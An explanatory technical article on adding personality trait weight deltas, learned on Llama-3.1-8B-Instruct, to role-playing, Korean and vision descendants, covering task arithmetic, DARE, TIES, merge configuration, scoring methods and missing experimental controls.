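# Transferring personality and value weight deltas to fine-tuned and multilingual versions of a language model

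## What is a trait delta, and how is a trait scored?

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that a program combines with the input text to predict the next word. Training changes those numbers. If a developer trains a model until its answers sound more outgoing, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones, the difference is a trait delta. The developer can save it as a file and add it to another model's weights, number by number, without further training.

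There is little direct evidence on whether the other model also becomes more outgoing, and most of it comes from one study. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) made ten trait deltas from a model in Meta's Llama family, a high and a low version for each of five personality traits. They then added these deltas to related models specialised for playing characters, speaking Korean or Chinese, or describing images.

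### Weights, training stages and the family tree

The Llama model has about 8 billion weights. A checkpoint is one saved set of those weights, stored on disk as a group of large files. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosts the Korean version, which the user sh2orc published as *Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct*. It has four weight files, the first of which is 4.98 gigabytes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The pretrained model has a rich command of language but does not follow instructions or behave like an assistant until it goes through post-training. This second stage usually includes instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. *Position* (2025),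 a paper on how to test pretrained models, explains that each training example pairs a user's instruction with a target response. In post-training, Meta also trains the model on human preferences between answers and adds safety measures. Meta released the 8-billion-weight model both after pretraining, as Llama 3.1 8B, and after post-training, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Fine-tuning is the general word for training a finished checkpoint further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anyone with the files can do it, so a popular checkpoint soon has a family:

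```
Llama-3.1-8B                            pretrained only
└── Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct               follows instructions
    ├── ten trait models                high or low on one trait each
    ├── role-playing models             Beethoven, Newton, Hermione ...
    ├── Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct    Korean
    └── Llama-3.1-8B-Vision             language part, plus an image encoder
```

Every model below a checkpoint in the tree is its descendant. In the main study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the source checkpoint, the model on which the traits were learned, and the role-playing, Korean and vision models are recipients. The recipients are therefore siblings of the trait models, and no recipient received the personality training. The method relies on a change learned on one branch having a similar effect on another.

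In the original paper, Sun and colleagues call their starting checkpoint the "pre-trained model", but it is the Instruct version, which has already been post-trained.

### The subtraction

Write θ for the full list of weights. The trait delta is

δ = θ(trait model) − θ(source checkpoint)

and the edited recipient is

θ(new) = θ(recipient) + α · δ

where α, the scaling coefficient, sets the dose. If some weight stood at 0.310 before the personality training and at 0.314 after it, the delta holds 0.004 in that position, and with α = 2 the recipient's weight in that position goes up by 0.008. Adding the delta back to the source checkpoint with α = 1 rebuilds the trait model exactly.

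The idea was applied to tasks before it was applied to personality. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined the same difference for tasks, called it a task vector, and showed that adding, subtracting and scaling such vectors can change what a model does. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the personality study as an extension of that work.

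Toxicity is the closest thing to a trait in the 2022 experiments. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting delta from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the reduction depended on the delta's direction, not only its size.

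They also ran an experiment close to a test of transfer, adding deltas from 427 public checkpoints to T5 models (a Google text model) that they had already fine-tuned on four language tasks. With the best delta for each task, the average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. Because this half-point gain came after a search through hundreds of candidates, it shows little more than that adding a delta from elsewhere doesn't necessarily break a fine-tuned model.

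The one formal condition Ilharco and colleagues state is that the two models must share an architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions, so that every number in the delta matches a weight in the model it is added to. The addition is then always possible, but the resulting model may not work.

### Two things that papers call a vector

A trait delta is a change to a model's weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt until someone edits them. Other methods work on activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anew for each prompt as it produces its next word.

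Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, use the activation method. They look for a direction r in a layer's activations that tracks a personality score, and they replace the activation h with h + αr while the model runs. The formula resembles the one for a trait delta, including the scaling coefficient, but adding r doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect ends when the program stops adding it. An activation direction is also far smaller than a trait delta, since it has one number for each activation in a layer rather than one for each weight in the model.

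Similar names are used for differences in weights and differences in activations, but evidence that an activation direction carries over between two models is not evidence that a weight delta does. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "persona vector" for a difference between average activations under two opposite prompts, which involves no fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues use "personality vector" for a difference in weights. Ilharco's group introduced "task vector" for weights, and a year later Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used it for an activation that a model forms from examples in its prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, note that the term is used for both weights and activations.

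### Personality traits and values

Sun and colleagues take their traits from the Big Five, the most widely used scheme in personality psychology. Psychologists arrived at it through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups descriptions which tend to go together in people. The five are:

- Openness: curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas.
- Conscientiousness: planning, diligence and following through.
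- Extraversion: sociability and energy in company.
- Agreeableness: warmth, politeness and concern for others.
- Neuroticism: a tendency to worry and to low moods. Some questionnaires, including the one that Frising and Balcells use, score the opposite end and call it emotional stability.

A trait score records only how a model's answers read, so it does not settle the dispute over whether language models have personalities in the human sense.

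A model's values are what it favours and what it refuses, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request or puts honesty above comfort. Meta's team set out to shape such behaviour in Llama 3 during post-training, through preference data and safety measures. The line between values and personality is not sharp. At a scaling coefficient of 2, the low-agreeableness model of Sun and colleagues wrote "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game", which most people would take as a statement of values as much as of temperament. But Sun and colleagues did not measure refusals or moral choices, and a shift in agreeableness is a poor substitute for measuring either.

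### The interview score

The main measure is the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Respondents rate how well each item describes them. Sun and colleagues argue that language models give unreliable answers to self-report questionnaires, so they turned the inventory into an interview. They tell the model to imagine that it is a real person, not a language model. They then ask each item as an open question, such as "Do you worry a lot?", and the model answers in its own words.

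A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores the reply. It receives the reply and an explanation of the trait, writes a short analysis, and gives a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the speaker does not show the trait at all, 3 is neutral, and 5 means they show it strongly. The researchers ran each experiment five times because the models' answers vary from run to run.

Ten people trained in a workshop scored a sample of 400 of the same answers to check the judge, GPT-4o. Its scores correlated 0.92 with the human scores. The human raters' scores correlated 0.85 with one another, so GPT-4o seems about as good as a trained person at scoring these answers.

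Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that marked every answer exactly one point too high would still reach 1.0. This does little harm to a transfer study, because if the judge makes the same error both times, subtracting the score before the delta from the score after it removes the error. But an error that differs between English and Korean answers would distort any comparison between the two languages, and the study reports no separate check of the judge on Korean or Chinese.

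The larger worry is probably that the interview measures only a model's self-description. A model instructed to imagine itself as a person may give answers that describe a love of parties, but its tone while fixing a spreadsheet may be quite different.

### The word-use score

The second measure goes some way towards meeting that worry. Sun and colleagues ask each model for a 300-word description of itself and run the text through LIWC-22, a program that reports how much of a text falls into categories such as positive tone or words about friends. They picked five categories for each trait from earlier research. For extraversion these are positive tone, emotion, affiliation, tentativeness and certainty. They rescale each category so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the trait's score is the plain average of the five:

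s = (1/5) · Σ (f − min f) / (max f − min f)

This scoring method is attractive because it doesn't rely on a human or model judge. Oddly, though, the formula Sun and colleagues print gives every category a plus sign. Negative emotion words count towards agreeableness, so a text that became kinder by dropping its hostile words would lose agreeableness points from that category. Tentativeness and certainty each count towards both extraversion and neuroticism.

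The results suggest that the word-use scores are noisy. When the researchers set all five traits at once with plain instructions in the prompt, the intended strengths correlated 0.83 on average with the interview scores but only 0.29 with the word-use scores. When they added five trait deltas together instead, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.18. Since prompting clearly works as measured by the interview, its 0.29 correlation with the word-use scores suggests a weakness in the word counts more than in prompting. The study also reports word-use scores only for the source models, so the interview is the only measure of traits in the role-playing, Korean and Chinese recipients.

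### The retained effect

A raw score on a recipient cannot show how much of a trait came across, because recipients start from different places. A ratio is more useful. Take the change in the trait score that the delta causes on the recipient, and divide it by the change on the source checkpoint:

retained effect = (recipient after − recipient before) / (source after − source before)

In an invented example, the high-extraversion delta raises the source checkpoint's extraversion score from 3.0 to 4.5, an increase of 1.5. It raises a Korean model's score from 2.8 to 3.7, an increase of 0.9. The retained effect is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. A retained effect of 0 means that nothing transferred, and a negative one means that the trait moved in the wrong direction.

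Sun and colleagues do not compute this ratio, but their scores for the ten trait models supply the bottom half of it:

| Trait | Source checkpoint | High-trait model | Change | Low-trait model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | +0.76 | 2.06 | −2.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | +1.24 | 2.02 | −1.63 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | +1.68 | 1.95 | −0.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | +0.45 | 1.33 | −2.91 |
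| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | +1.81 | 2.20 | −0.37 |

Scores can't go below 1 or above 5, which can make the retained effect too high or too low. Openness is the worst case. The source checkpoint already scores 4.24, and training raises it to the maximum of 5.00, so the delta may be stronger than the 0.76 increase shows. A hypothetical recipient that rises from 3.0 to 4.5 would have a retained effect of 1.5 / 0.76, or nearly 200%, only because it started further from the maximum. A recipient that starts at 4.6 can gain at most 0.4, which caps its retained effect at 53% however well the delta works. The minimum score limits low-trait deltas in the same way. The low-agreeableness delta lowers the source checkpoint's score by 2.91 points, but a role-played villain who starts at 2.5 can drop by only 1.5.

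The retained effect is also less reliable when a delta changes the source checkpoint's score only slightly. The low-neuroticism delta lowers that score by just 0.37, so a change of 0.1 in a recipient's score moves the retained effect by 27 percentage points. For that delta, and for high agreeableness, the raw scores are safer to use than the retained effect.

The changes in the table are for a scaling coefficient of 1, but Sun and colleagues added the deltas to their recipients with a coefficient of 1.4. A retained effect of 100% therefore means that the recipient changed as much as the source checkpoint did, but with a delta 40% larger.

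## How is a trait delta added to a model that has been fine-tuned for something else?

Sun and colleagues multiply the trait delta by 1.4 and the recipient model's own specialisation by 0.6. The transfer results should therefore be read as the combined effect of adding the trait and weakening the specialisation.

### Training the ten deltas

Sun and colleagues made ten trait models by fine-tuning separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on its own 10,000 dialogues from the 100,000 in Big5-Chat. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies token by token. Earlier work had found that this instils a personality better than training on preferences between replies.

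Each copy trained on its dialogues three times in batches of 64, for a total of about 470 updates. This took roughly 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. The peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.000005.

The study does not report how large the numbers in the deltas are, but they can be roughly estimated. Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each update, and the learning rate fell during this run. If the researchers used Adam, few weights can have moved by much more than 0.001.

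These small changes are enough to produce the trait scores in the earlier table. Sun and colleagues then tried each delta with 20 coefficients, from 0.1 to 2.0, which made 200 models. The coefficient and the trait score correlated above 0.9, and agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed about the same throughout. A coefficient of 1.4 is therefore well inside the range that works on the source checkpoint.

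The deltas contain more than their intended traits, though. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite directions. It was above 0.3 across the ten deltas, even though half of them strengthen a trait and half weaken one.

A subtraction test also suggests this problem. Subtracting the high-extraversion delta lowered the source checkpoint's extraversion from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting a low-trait delta should raise the trait, but the reported scores fell for all five traits, including openness from 4.24 to 3.44 and neuroticism from 2.57 to 1.75, although Sun and colleagues write that they rose. Some answers contained disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

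This is probably because every delta carries a general habit of chatting like a person along with its trait, so subtracting the delta removes both. If so, adding a delta would also give the recipient model some of that habit. Taking half the difference between a trait's high and low deltas should cancel most of this shared habit, but the study reports no such experiment.

### The 0.6 and 1.4 formula

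Call the recipient's own descendant delta D. It is the recipient's weights minus those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the ancestor of both the recipient and the trait models. Sun and colleagues build the edited model from the ancestor upwards:

θ(new) = θ(ancestor) + 0.6 · D + 1.4 · δ

Since the recipient is the ancestor plus D, the same formula can start from the recipient:

θ(new) = θ(recipient) − 0.4 · D + 1.4 · δ

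The edited model is thus the recipient minus 40% of its own specialisation, plus an amplified trait. Plain addition would leave the specialisation alone. Two invented weights show the difference:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recipient | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Descendant delta | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Trait delta | 0 | +0.10 |
| Result of plain addition | 1.20 | 0.50 |
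| Result of the 0.6 and 1.4 formula | 1.12 | 0.58 |

The trait delta for weight 1 is zero, but the weight still drops from 1.20 to 1.12 because the formula removes 40% of the change made by the recipient's fine-tuning. Weight 2 rises by 0.18, from 0.40 to 0.58. The amplified trait delta adds 0.14, and removing 40% of the fine-tuning change adds the other 0.04.

This makes the trait scores harder to interpret. If role-play training had lowered a character's extraversion from 2.8 to 2.3, undoing 40% of that training might raise the score by about 0.2 with no trait delta at all. Scoring a model built as ancestor + 0.6 · D would test for this effect. Sun and colleagues report no such control and compare the edited model with the unedited recipient. The effect matters little for large shifts, but a shift of two or three tenths of a point could come entirely from scaling D by 0.6.

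The researchers don't explain why they chose 0.6 and 1.4, which add up to 2.0. They may have wanted to stay within that total because, in their experiments with five traits at once, AlpacaEval scores dropped once the coefficients added up to more than 2.0.

The same pair is applied to the role-playing, Korean and vision recipients. In the vision model, the formula applies only to the language part. The image encoder and the small projector that connects it to the language part have no counterparts in the trait models, so they stay unchanged.

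### DARE

The descendant delta and the trait delta may change the same weight in opposite directions, as with weight 2 above, so that each cancels part of the other. Researchers call this interference. To reduce it, Sun and colleagues use two published methods, DARE for the role-playing and Korean recipients and TIES for the vision recipient.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, which stands for "drop and rescale". It sets a random share p of the delta's numbers to zero and enlarges the rest to make up for the loss:

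δ̂ = (1 − m) · δ / (1 − p), where m is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0

A drop rate of 0.5 sets half of the delta's numbers to zero and doubles the rest. A drop rate of 0.9 keeps one number in ten and multiplies it by ten.

It may seem odd that a model can survive this. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up thousands of products. Each number in the delta has a chance of 1 − p of surviving and grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so the expected sum is the same as before. Yu and colleagues prove this much and call the proof rough. It covers only the average, and any single draw will miss the average by some amount. If x is the input that each weight multiplies, the variance of the miss is

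p/(1 − p) · Σ (δ · x)²

The factor in front is 1 at a drop rate of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so heavy dropping is safe only when the numbers in the delta are tiny. This fits the experiments by Yu and colleagues, who found that DARE can remove 90% of a delta with little loss when most of its numbers are within about 0.002 of zero, and that it may fail when they are larger. If the estimate above is right, the trait deltas are small enough for heavy dropping.

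Rescaling is essential. When 90% of the delta was dropped from WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, and the rest was rescaled, the layer outputs kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested merging methods on a small encoder model. When it dropped 90% of four skill deltas without rescaling, the merged model kept only 22% of the gain from fine-tuning.

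It is less clear how much DARE reduces interference. If it sets a random half of each delta's numbers to zero, both deltas are nonzero at only a quarter of the positions, so they collide less often. But DARE also doubles the remaining numbers, which makes each remaining collision larger and leaves the expected sum exactly the same as with plain addition.

Yu and colleagues merged pairs of 13-billion-weight models with and without it, and the results were mixed. When they merged an instruction model with a coding model, it raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.70 to 35.98. When they merged the instruction model with a mathematics model, it lowered the HumanEval score from 28.66 to 26.83 and barely changed the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (66.34 to 66.26).

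Researchers also disagree about why randomly dropping numbers from a delta does so little harm. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. Its experiments replace the random drop with a rule that scales all the negative numbers in a delta by one factor and all the positive ones by another. It concludes that performance depends on randomness in the product of each number and the loss gradient (how strongly the model's error responds to that weight), rather than in the numbers themselves.

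The best evidence for using DARE on personality comes from merging all five traits at once. In that test, DARE raised the average correlation between intended and measured strength from 0.58 to 0.65 on Llama and from 0.55 to 0.61 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an Alibaba model on which Sun and colleagues repeated part of the study. Every transfer to a recipient that they report used DARE or TIES, so how much either method contributes to transfer is unknown.

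The study used a drop rate of 0.5 for the five-trait merges but gives no separate rate for the transfers. The best rate seems to depend on the model and the task. For example, *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) got its best results at 0.3 when merging skills into Google's Gemma-2-9B.

### TIES

TIES tackles the collisions directly. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe three steps:

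1. Trim. In each delta, keep the largest numbers and set the rest to zero. The standard recipe keeps the top 20%, because across eleven fine-tuned models this did about as well as keeping everything.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining numbers from all the deltas. The sign of the total wins.
3. Merge. Average only the numbers that have the winning sign, and ignore zeros.

For weight 2 in the table, with the coefficients applied first and no trimming, the descendant delta contributes −0.06 and the trait delta +0.14. The total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.06 and the weight becomes 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64, compared with 0.58 without TIES. The trait gets its full effect on that weight, and the recipient loses all of its specialisation there. When two deltas have the same sign, TIES averages them instead of adding them, so +0.06 and +0.14 would give +0.10 rather than +0.20.

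Yadav and colleagues found that signs conflict even between two deltas, and more often as the number of deltas grows. In their tests, TIES usually beat plain task arithmetic, but it scored lower on the T5-Base language model when there was no data for tuning the settings (69.7 against 73.2).

The case for using TIES on trait deltas is weak. When Sun and colleagues merged five traits, TIES scored the same as plain addition on Llama (0.58) and much worse on Qwen (0.31 against 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of TIES to its trimming step, because the small values it removes matter in aggregate. When they merged the instruction and coding models, TIES alone reduced the HumanEval score to 0, while applying DARE before TIES raised it to 18.29.

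Sun and colleagues don't explain why they switched to TIES for the vision model. They report a trimming rate of 0.7 for the five-trait merges, which by the definition in their appendix keeps the top 70%, so they trim far less than the standard recipe does.

### Running the merge

Nobody has to write this arithmetic by hand. Arcee's *mergekit*, a free toolkit from an American AI company, reads a short configuration file and writes out the merged model. It can run without a graphics processor. A configuration for the Korean recipient would look roughly like this:

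```
merge_method: dare_linear
base_model: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
models:
  - model: Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct
    parameters: {weight: 0.6, density: 0.5}
  - model: high-extraversion-model
    parameters: {weight: 1.4, density: 0.5}
dtype: float32
```

The density is the share of each delta to keep, so 0.5 means a drop rate of 0.5. The method's name specifies how to thin each delta (trimming or DARE) and how to combine the results (a plain weighted sum or the TIES vote). Here "dare_linear" means DARE followed by a weighted sum. The documentation of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's machine-learning platform, lists the two choices separately.

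The file lists whole models, and the tool computes the deltas by subtraction, so someone who has only a saved trait delta must first add it to the source checkpoint to rebuild the trait model.

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all require a base model in Arcee's toolkit, and this must be the common ancestor of the trait model and the recipient. If the recipient is named as the base instead, the tool computes the trait model minus the recipient, which equals δ − D. Adding that difference at a weight of 1 and without thinning turns the recipient into the trait model and removes its Korean training.

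*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a deliberate use of this set-up, with a vision model as the base and a language model as the only other input. With only one delta, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, so it just trims the delta and adds it to the base.

Normalisation, an option in PaddlePaddle's linear method, also needs checking. If a tool rescales the weights to sum to 1, then 0.6 and 1.4 become 0.3 and 0.7, half the intended strength of each.

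### Compatibility checks

A merge can finish without an error message and still produce a broken model. Six things are worth checking first.

A fine-tuning delta needs to be computed from the model that was actually fine-tuned, and model names can be misleading about which one that was. WizardCoder-Python-13B looks like a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its developers started from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When Yu and colleagues computed its delta from Llama 2 instead and used DARE to drop only 10% of it, the HumanEval score fell from 63.41 to 0. Most values in the delta from Code Llama were within 0.0002 of zero, while those in the delta from Llama 2 were often larger than 0.01 in magnitude. If a supposed fine-tuning delta has many values that large, the ancestor is probably wrong or the later training was very heavy.

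Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same layers, so a program can subtract either one from a trait model without raising an error. If the trait model was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting Llama-3.1-8B would put all of Meta's post-training into the trait delta.

The delta and the model must share an architecture, so each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) must have the same shape in both. This rules out models of a different size and nearly all models from a different family.

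**Added vocabulary.** A model stores one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Developers who adapt a model to a new language sometimes add tokens, so the recipient has more rows than the delta. The rows must also be in the same order, so that row 5,000 stands for the same token in every model. Arcee's toolkit can build a joint vocabulary and fill in missing rows. If the base model has the token, the tool copies the base model's row into any model that lacks it. If only one model has the token, the tool copies that model's row into all the others. A token that exists only in the Korean model should then keep its row unchanged, since every model in the merge has the same row for it and the differences are zero. If the configuration asks for the base model's vocabulary instead, the merged model loses the new tokens.

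**Chat template.** Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The edited model should normally keep the recipient's template. The automatic setting in Arcee's toolkit picks the most common template among the input models, so it could pick the wrong one if the ancestor and the trait model use the Llama 3 template and the recipient uses another. The trait may still come out weaker if the recipient's template differs from the source checkpoint's, because the trait model was trained on the latter.

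**Numerical precision.** Sun and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00005 to a weight of that size has no effect after rounding. Rounding can also cancel amplification, because if trait training moved a weight by one step, a change amplified to 1.4 steps rounds back to one. Most of these errors should average out over a layer, but it still makes sense to do the arithmetic in 32 bits and round once at the end, so the configuration above sets the data type to float32.

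**Low-rank adapters.** Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix. Their product BA, times a fixed scale, is the change to the weights. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, and the full change holds 16.8 million. An adapter must therefore be multiplied out before anyone can add it as a delta. Adding the thin matrices of two adapters directly gives the wrong answer, because

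(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. Arcee's toolkit also has a command for the reverse operation, which compresses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into an adapter. The result is an approximation, so a trait delta that has gone through it may already have lost some of its effect before it reaches the recipient.

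## Does the trait survive in role-playing, specialist and vision models?

A role-playing model is a hard case for trait transfer because its fine-tuning has already given it a personality. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Character-LLM, a dataset that Shao and colleagues published in 2023 for teaching models to play characters such as Beethoven, Newton, Hermione and Voldemort. Sun's team wanted to change one trait of one character at a time, for example to make Beethoven more outgoing.

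The high-extraversion delta made the Beethoven model more extraverted, at least by its interview score, which rose from 2.4 to 3.9. The interview is the only trait measure for these role-playing models. Asked if it is sometimes shy or inhibited, the unedited model answers "I am indeed shy and inhibited at times" and describes an isolated childhood, while the edited model replies "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." Sun and colleagues report similar results for the other pairs of character and trait, but they only plot those scores and discuss only Beethoven's in the text.

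The same delta raised the source checkpoint's score by 1.68 points, so Beethoven retained 1.5 / 1.68, or 89%, of the effect. That figure is probably a little high, because Beethoven received a dose of 1.4 and the source checkpoint a dose of 1. At a dose of 1.4, the source checkpoint should score between 4.48 and the maximum of 5.00, so the retained effect at equal doses is between 68% and 89%.

### The missing control run

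The trait delta's share of the rise is unknown because there is no run with Beethoven's own training at 0.6 and no trait delta, but the published scores put some limits on that share.

| Model | Extraversion |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ancestor | 2.80 |
| Beethoven, unedited | 2.4 |
| Beethoven at 0.6, no trait delta | not reported (about 2.56 if the score moves in proportion) |
| Beethoven at 0.6, with the high-extraversion delta at 1.4 | 3.9 |

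The ancestor is only 0.4 points more extraverted than Beethoven, so undoing 40% of the character training should raise the score by about 0.16 points. Even if the merge had undone all of that training, the score would have risen only to 2.80, and the trait delta would still have to account for the remaining 1.1 points. Combining this worst case with the strictest dose correction gives a retained effect of 1.1 / 2.20, or 50%. The delta therefore probably kept between half and nine-tenths of its effect. This assumes that a half-trained Beethoven would score somewhere between the ancestor and the full Beethoven, which is likely but untested.

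Hermione is a much weaker case. Replies from her unedited model describe how much she worries, while the ancestor scores only 2.57 on neuroticism. If Hermione started at 3.5, an invented figure, undoing 40% of her training would lower her score by 0.37, the same amount that the low-neuroticism delta takes off the source checkpoint. The weakened character training might therefore calm Hermione as much as the delta does. Voldemort with low conscientiousness and Newton with low openness are safer cases, since those deltas lower the source checkpoint's scores by 1.63 and 2.18 points.

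The experiment also lacks a control for conversational style. The trait deltas all make a model chat more like a person, which may well raise Beethoven's extraversion score. Adding a neutral delta to Beethoven, made by fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue with no target trait, would show how much of the rise comes from this style alone.

This run is worth doing because training a model to be neutral can change its behaviour. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained ten Big Five adapters on the same Llama checkpoint, along with a control adapter whose written instructions told it not to vary on any of the five traits. On a test where a user wrongly objects to the model's answer, the control changed the rate of mistaken apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Baines and colleagues used a different training recipe, with preference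 pairs followed by text in which the model reflects on itself, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to the deltas from Big5-Chat.

Comparing the high and low deltas, each added separately to the same character, would deal with both problems without any new training. If the character's own delta is kept at 0.6 in both cases, both effects should largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

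That still leaves out the case that matters most to someone with a finished model, which is simply adding the delta to that model unaltered. All the character results come from a Beethoven model that had already been moved 40% of the way back towards the model on which the delta was learned. A delta may well work better on this partly reverted model than on the intact one.

### Is it still Beethoven?

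Sun and colleagues did not test whether the edited characters stay in character. They print a few before-and-after answers that they chose as examples, and some suggest that the characters do while others suggest that they don't.

Newton with low openness calls himself a man of reason and still talks about observation and experiment. Voldemort with low conscientiousness says "Plans are for the weak", which sounds like Voldemort. But he also boasts of his ability to execute, which doesn't suggest a careless person. Beethoven gives his own name in the answer about shyness. When asked whether he is sociable, the unedited model mentions composing and a passion for music, while the edited one calls itself "a social butterfly" and doesn't mention music.

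Hermione changes the most. Before the merge, she worries about Ron, Harry and the mission to defeat Voldemort. Afterwards, she is a planner who likes to be prepared, and nothing in the answer identifies her as Hermione.

It is hard to tell from this what caused the loss. A Hermione who doesn't worry has less reason to mention Voldemort, who was one of her worries in the first answer. Weakening the character training to 0.6 could have had the same result. The prompt may also matter, because naming a character there could keep it recognisable after most of the training had gone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, can play a famous composer if a prompt names him. Sun and colleagues print no separate prompt for the character interviews.

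A proper test would be easy to run. Judges could read answers with the names removed and guess who is speaking, and the interviewer could ask about facts from each character's life. Without such a test, the fair reading is that the characters picked up the trait but lost some of their characterization.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a delta learned on a plain assistant works on a character model such as Beethoven because the source checkpoint already represents the five traits internally and the delta mostly activates those representations. If so, the delta should affect any descendant that keeps them. To support this, they compared hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, on the interview questions. The hidden states of a trait model had a cosine similarity above 0.90 to those of the unmodified checkpoint prompted to have the same trait. This evidence is suggestive but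 not strong, because two closely related models reading similar text tend to have similar hidden states whatever their personalities. Sun and colleagues also made the comparison only on the source checkpoint, not on a character model.

No one has settled the general question since. Baines and colleagues list as an open problem whether their adapters would still apply cleanly to a model fine-tuned to have a very different persona.

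### The vision model

In Llama-3.1-8B-Vision, an image encoder called SigLIP turns a picture into numbers, a projector converts them into a form the language part can use, and the language part generates the answer. Sun and colleagues extracted the language part and subtracted the ancestor's weights from its weights to get the descendant delta. They then applied the usual formula to that part alone.

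How much this result shows about transfer depends on whether the vision model's language part was fine-tuned, which the paper doesn't report. Developers sometimes train only the projector and leave the language part unchanged. If that happened here, the descendant delta is zero, the 0.6 has no effect, and the language part is the source checkpoint with a trait added. The experiment would then show that a trait can affect answers about pictures, but not whether the trait survives further fine-tuning. Anyone with both sets of weights could check by subtracting one from the other.

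Sun and colleagues used PsychoFlickr, a collection of photographs liked by 300 Flickr users, with Big Five scores for each user. For each end of each trait, they picked pictures liked by the five users who fitted it best, 200 pictures in all. (Their description is slightly unclear, because 20 pictures from each of five users would make 100 for each end of a trait, but a total of 200 works out to only 20.) They asked the model how the scene made it feel, and why.

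Ten people then compared two merged models' answers to the same picture, one from a model with the high version of a trait and one from a model with the low version, and judged which answer was more favourable, with ties allowed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models clearly preferred pictures that matched their traits, so that a model with the high-extraversion delta responded more favourably to pictures that extraverted users had liked.

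This design is better than the one for the characters. Both models have the language part's own delta at 0.6, so any weakening is the same in both, and the difference between them comes from the trait deltas. The design also tests something other than self-description, because the model is talking about a photograph.

This measure is loose, though. A highly extraverted model probably sounds more enthusiastic about everything, and it could win on the extraverts' pictures for that reason alone. To show matching, the low-extraversion model would also have to win on the pictures that introverts liked. This can be checked because the pictures were chosen from both ends of each trait, and the conclusion implies that the pattern held, but the text doesn't report a significance test or how closely the ten judges agreed.

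It is also unclear whether the delta changed how the model interprets an image, which is how Sun and colleagues describe the result. The language part of both models received the same numbers from each picture, so a change in how it writes about feelings would be enough to produce the result. Nobody gave the vision model the personality interview, so there is no score from which to calculate a retained effect.

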